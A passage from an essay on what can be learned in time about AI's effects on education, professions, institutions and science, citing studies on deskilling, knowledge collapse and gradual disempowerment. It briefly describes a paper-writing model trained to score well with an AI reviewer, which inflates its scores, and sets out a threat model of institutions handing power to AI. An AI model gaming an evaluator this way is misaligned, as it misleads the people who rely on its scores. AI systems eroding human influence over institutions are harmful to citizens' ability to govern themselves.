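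Official rules can also create comparison groups. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Researchers can compare those children with earlier Australian cohorts and with children elsewhere, though some children will get around the rule and countries differ in many other ways.

Researchers may still be able to make some comparisons after nearly everyone uses AI. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes a study of an American maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on written problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also got worse at the written problems relative to the graph ones. The study could compare each student's work on written problems with the same student's work on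 graph problems. Newer chatbots can read graphs, so this comparison won't last.

### Who should go without?

A comparison group may miss out on something useful. Judging by the Tennessee results, pupils who get another year of ordinary remedial lessons instead would fall behind only slightly, by about 0.07 standard deviations. The Turkish results suggest that pupils may be better off without an unrestricted chatbot. A lottery for access is easy to defend while the evidence is this mixed.

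The lottery would be harder to defend if AI tutors became as good as human ones. Human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, while the Tennessee programme cost about $15. Rich families could buy a tutor if their children lost the lottery, so most of the children without one would be poor.

One compromise is to delay some students' access to AI rather than deny it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students learning to write proofs got an AI tool about midway through the course and 78 got it later. Earlier access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points but produced no detectable gain on an exam taken without AI. However, the comparison ended once the second group got the tool.

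If some children started using AI two or three years later than others, researchers could still study the effects of that difference when the children were adults. Researchers would learn more from a longer delay, but the waiting children might also lose more. Schools could reduce that loss by spending the same money on something else for them, such as extra time with a teacher.

Companions raise the opposite problem, because few parents would let a researcher assign their child an artificial friend to see whether it does harm. Researchers could instead recruit families who already want to limit their children's use, and offer half of them help immediately and the rest the same help a year later.

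## What can be learned in time about AI in institutions and in science?

AI is already changing how people work in institutions and choose research topics, and people will have to judge most of those changes before the long-term results arrive. A school system gets a new class of five-year-olds every autumn, but a country has only one constitution at a time, and a profession may need decades to replace its experienced members. It can also take decades for anyone to see what a scientific discovery is good for.

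### How many rounds does history offer?

Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that past generations would not govern living ones. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that only half last longer than that. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of the 900 or so national constitutions ever enacted had lasted a century.

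Even nine hundred constitutions provide limited experience, because some parts of a constitution take a long time to show their effects. A rule that judges serve for life might need fifty years before judges chosen under it have shaped most of the law. If constitutions failed at a constant rate, with half gone after nineteen years, only 16 per cent would last fifty years. Ginsburg describes a lot of "infant mortality" in the University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007), so the real rate is higher at the start. Even so, most designs disappear before anyone can see their slower effects.

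The failures are also hard to learn from. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. A good constitution may therefore end because of an invasion, while a worse one survives in a peaceful country.

Building a competent state takes about as long. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* found that the twenty fastest-reforming countries of the twentieth century took an average of 17 years to get the army out of politics, 20 to build a reasonably effective civil service and 27 to bring corruption under control. Even in one of these countries, someone with a 40-year career would see at most two rounds of civil service reform.

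Governments can copy countries that have already succeeded, but they often copy only the appearance, as Lant Pritchett and his colleagues have described. For example, a government sets up an anti-corruption agency modelled on an admired foreign one and passes the matching laws, while officials go on taking bribes. When the agency fails, nobody learns much about the original design.

A result may arrive too late to use. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, a former leader of an evidence team in the White House budget office reports that evaluations of federal programmes routinely finished after the budget decisions they were supposed to inform. That team no longer exists, which is a further problem for slow results, because somebody has to keep the records until the results arrive.

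### When AI takes over junior work

Junior lawyers, engineers and analysts do routine work partly because it needs doing and partly because they learn from it. If AI does that work instead, a firm saves money immediately but has fewer experienced people to fill senior roles many years later.

Suppose a profession hires 100 juniors a year. Each takes ten years to become a senior and then works as one for thirty years, so the number of seniors stays at 3,000. In 2026, AI starts doing half of the junior work, and firms start hiring 50 juniors a year instead. In 2041, they notice that seniors are scarce and go back to hiring 100.

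| Start of year | Juniors hired that year | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 2036 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 2041 | 100 | 2,750 |
| 2051 | 100 | 2,250 |
| 2066 | 100 | 2,250 |
| 2081 | 100 | 3,000 |

For the first ten years the number of seniors doesn't change, because people hired before 2026 are still becoming seniors. By 2041 the profession is short of 250 seniors. The firms react immediately, but the shortage triples over the next decade while the new recruits train. The profession doesn't recover from the fifteen-year cut until 2081 unless firms hire more than 100 people a year to catch up.

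The shortage would do no harm if AI could do most of the senior work by 2041, and it would be smaller if AI helped juniors learn the job in five years instead of ten. Both are quite possible. But the firms have to choose how many juniors to hire in 2026. If they hire fewer because they expect AI to replace seniors, and it doesn't, they can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers might make that bet without realising it. AI produces plausible work, so they conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work, and they stop hiring. Rohde bases this theory on other people's studies and presents no new data.

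There is some evidence that hiring has changed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they didn't find large losses across the whole workforce. The employment gap also doesn't show how good the next generation of senior workers will be.

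Skills could suffer even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which juniors become as skilled as the expert they work for. For example, a brilliant engineer might run two projects with five juniors on each. If automation cuts each team to three, the four juniors she no longer needs go to a weaker firm that couldn't have hired them before. Total output rises immediately, but those four now learn from a worse engineer and will later pass on what they learned.

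They would have worked for less to stay with her. In Ide's model they can't, because the best experts already have more applicants than places at a wage of zero, and juniors can't borrow against know-how that a bank can't inspect or repossess.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it reduces supervision enough for the engineer to run four projects with three juniors each, twelve people learn from her instead of ten, and good practice spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first effect better, but calls it preliminary. The evidence doesn't yet show where the displaced juniors went or whom they learned from. Researchers could start recording this now, long before those juniors become seniors.

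### Is skill already fading?

Some effects on skill appear within an hour. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 17 per cent lower, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which gave them practice they would need to check AI-written code later.

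Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The experiment also can't show whether the lower scorers would have caught up after a month of using the library. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so even an experiment that lasts about an hour can fail to keep its comparison group from using AI.

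Experienced people may lose skills they already have. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment in a hospital group with five sites. This is the study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cited. Of the 42 participants, 34 were doctors, physicists or dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the treatment plans), and eight were administrators.

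Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans got slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning without the system. A couple of them made a plan from scratch in an informal exercise and took longer than they used to. One administrator who looked at the performance figures asked what the problem was.

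The study doesn't show how much manual skill the dosimetrists lost, because nobody tested their skills at the start and there was no comparison group. People may also feel rusty when they aren't. The study still gives good reasons to measure the loss.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The detection rate is still a useful early indicator because earlier research had linked it to later cancers.

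New entrants may be more vulnerable because they have no earlier skill to rely on. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practised differently from older ones, in a pattern consistent with practising with AI. Established users switching to AI didn't explain the difference, but the data couldn't show that AI had caused it.

Regular tests without AI would give feedback on this slow problem every few months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the necessary instruments already exist. A team that did one plan in twenty by hand would keep 95 per cent of the time that AI saves, and would find out whether it could still manage when the system failed. One of the physicists had a quicker method. His team competed for a coffee by guessing what the AI would recommend before running it, and the closest guess won.

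Such tests show whether people have kept today's skills. They can't show which of those skills a senior will need in 2041.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

When a programmer solves a strange error and posts the solution online, other people benefit. If an AI system solves it for her in private, she may not post it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if this became normal.

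In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. When people learn about their own case, they also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. AI gives good advice on the particular case, so people learn less and add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile, old knowledge becomes less useful as the world changes.

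Let X be the stock of general knowledge, A what one generation's learning adds and S how much the world changes before the next. Then

X in the next generation = 1 / (1/(X + A) + S)

Suppose X is 5, A is 5 and S is 0.1. Learning raises the stock to 10, change brings it back to 5, and the next generation starts from 5 again. If A falls to 2.5 and stays there, the stock settles at about 3.9. If learning stops, the stock falls to 2.5 in two generations and keeps falling towards zero.

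So halving what people contribute would reduce the stock by only about a fifth if nothing else changed. A collapse requires a second effect. As general knowledge shrinks, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people make even less effort. Whether this becomes a spiral depends on α, which measures how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as people make more of it. When α is low, people cut their effort sharply if its benefits fall.

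When the stock is small, sustaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people supply effort proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). The table shows what happens if the stock falls to a tenth of its size.

| α | Effort needed falls to | Effort people make falls to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/100 | 1/10 | Knowledge recovers |
| 1.2 | 1/100 | 1/316 | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

Below a threshold of α = 1.25, sufficiently accurate AI removes the healthy outcome, and knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off.

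*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured α, and it questions the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and his co-authors relax that assumption in an extension of their model, where some knowledge survives even without human effort. Another reply, Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that each generation in the model consists of identical people who don't overlap with the next. In real life, older people who learned before AI can keep teaching for decades, which might prevent a collapse, or at least delay the signs of one.

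Activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has fallen, by 25 per cent according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. That fits the first step of the model, but it's much weaker evidence for the spiral, because nobody knows how closely the number of posts tracks what programmers as a group understand.

The model's remedy, described in Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), is a temporary ban on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. To set the limit, a government would also have to know where the tipping point was, which nobody knows, and it could observe that directly only by getting dangerously close. Better ways of sharing what people learn are a safer choice, because in the model they help at any value of α.

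### Losing influence without a signal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from knowledge to power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they'll refuse.

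Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second source of influence would weaken if AI did most of the work. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might treat its citizens as some oil-rich governments treat theirs. Companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

Institutions could hand their work over to AI without any single step looking like a mistake. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules may produce better rules faster, while elections go on as before. By the time people want something that the AI-run institutions don't provide, they may have little bargaining power left. Unlike a trial of a reading programme, this process has no set date when the result will be known.

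The main reply is that people would have AI systems too. If those systems did what their users wanted, citizens could ask them to watch for a loss of influence, explain it and help organise against it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would notice, but it is less convincing on whether people could then act together, because a company or country that slowed down alone might lose to competitors. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly argues that systems which each follow their users' wishes can still cause harm collectively.

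The history of oil states offers only limited evidence about how AI might affect democracy. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already old. Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally hinders democracy. Michael Ross found that it does, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. If researchers can't agree after a century of oil, a decade of AI is unlikely to show how AI affects democracy. Governments could still track some early indicators, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and how often officials overrule an AI recommendation.

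### Correct today, important in thirty years

Some scientific results can be checked quickly. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The check may take minutes, but writing the proof in that language can take much longer. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, and his team finished a formal version in 2014. AI could make writing formal proofs much faster, and a system learning to prove theorems can get thousands of results a day from the checker.

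A proof assistant can't determine whether a theorem matters. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct an object from its projections. His work became important to medicine in the 1970s, when engineers built scanners that reconstruct a slice of the body from X-rays. A reviewer in 1920 could have confirmed that Radon was right but could not have foreseen the scanner.

Researchers call papers like this "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched 22 million papers for them. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

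B = Σ (line(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One that gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next scores 90. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and found that extreme cases are more common than earlier researchers had thought.

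The wait for a discovery to be recognized seems to have grown, judging by Nobel prizes. *Growing time lag threatens Nobels* (Fortunato and colleagues, 2014) compared, across periods, how often a prize came more than twenty years after the discovery.

| Prize | Before 1940 | Since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 45% |

Part of the growth in the delay between discoveries and Nobel Prizes may come from a backlog, since at most three people can share a prize and there are more discoveries to reward. Sometimes the committee is waiting for proof. Peter Higgs predicted his particle in 1964 and got the prize in 2013, a year after physicists found it. Recognition can be fast when other scientists start using a result straight away. The developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared a prize in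 2024, four years after its breakthrough. A result's importance can become clear within a few years, but nobody can tell in advance which modest-looking results will take decades to prove important.

### Training models to recognise importance

Some researchers now train AI on early signs of importance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used about 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to train a model to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The model's choices then served as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. The first model outperformed larger general-purpose models, and it also worked on later papers and in fields outside its training data.

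This is a real achievement, but the skill is in predicting what other scientists will soon cite. A paper that will get few citations until 2045 appears in the training data as the less important of its pair. Novel papers are especially likely to be underrated in this way. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that papers combining earlier work in unusual ways were more likely than others to become very highly cited in the long run, but did worse when only citations from the first few years were counted.

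Reviewers' scores arrive even sooner. *CycleResearcher* (Weng and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to write papers and another to review them. The reviewing model predicted a paper's score with about 27 per cent less error than an individual human reviewer. It gave the AI-written papers an average of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for papers accepted by a conference. But the writing model was trained to score well with that kind of reviewer, so its papers' scores are weak evidence of their scientific quality.

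Even human reviewers may not recognise important work. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge some of the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up the papers years later and found no correlation between scores and citations among those accepted. Reviewers may still do well at rejecting bad papers, but a model trained on their scores would learn little about which good papers will matter.

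Carrying out an idea is a better indicator of its value. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers either an AI's idea or a human expert's. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours turning the idea into a short paper. An earlier study had found that reviewers considered AI ideas more novel than human ones. After a few months of work, the AI ideas' scores had fallen much further than the human ones', and the lead had disappeared. The reviewers still had to guess whether any of the papers would matter in thirty years.

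### A narrower range of research

Nobody knows which topics will prove important, so science depends on many people trying different ones. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) suggests that AI may be reducing that variety. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI.

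Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But with AI, the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63 per cent and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent. This is probably because AI works best where a lot of data already exists, which draws people towards established questions.

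These comparisons are between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt AI first, and they would have published more even without it. Most of the papers also predate the newest systems, which can process a wide range of text and might be better at suggesting neglected topics.

The loss of range is also small so far. Suppose each of 100 topics has a separate 2 per cent chance of leading to a major discovery. The chance of at least one discovery is 87 per cent. With 95 topics it is still 85 per cent, but with 50 it falls to 64 per cent. Losing 5 per cent of topics would therefore matter little unless the decline continued or the lost topics were the unusual ones most likely to surprise everyone. I am more concerned about the combination with rewards for early citations. A young scientist who sees AI users getting nearly five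 times as many citations has a strong reason to use AI too, even if that narrows the range of science.

### Many laboratories, many governments

Science and government can both run trials in parallel, since thousands of laboratories can follow different hunches and nearly 200 countries can adopt different rules for AI. Science makes better use of this because a laboratory that backs the wrong idea mostly wastes its own time and money, while a country that makes a bad choice imposes it on everyone there. Scientific papers also stay available, so engineers could still use Radon's mathematics more than fifty years later. But if a profession loses a skill that its members never fully wrote down, nobody can look it up when it turns out to matter.

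Laboratories that consult the same AI model may all overlook the same topic, and ministries that share a model may all adopt the same bad rule. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem using a theoretical model in which an AI system gathers what people believe and feeds it back to them. In that model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject. Fast updating also made it harder to find a way of training the system that reliably improved learning. Real laboratories have other sources of ideas, including their own failed experiments, so the effect may be milder in practice.

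Funders can protect some variety at little expense by awarding some grants by lottery, as the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have done among applications that met a basic standard. If a funder used an AI system to choose half of its grants and a lottery to choose the rest, it could compare the two groups in 2046 to judge the system's choices. Some of the lottery money would probably also go to topics that the system would never have picked.

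A hospital group could introduce a planning system at its sites in random order and test everyone's manual skills beforehand. It would know within a year or two whether those skills were fading, while some sites still had people who could teach them.
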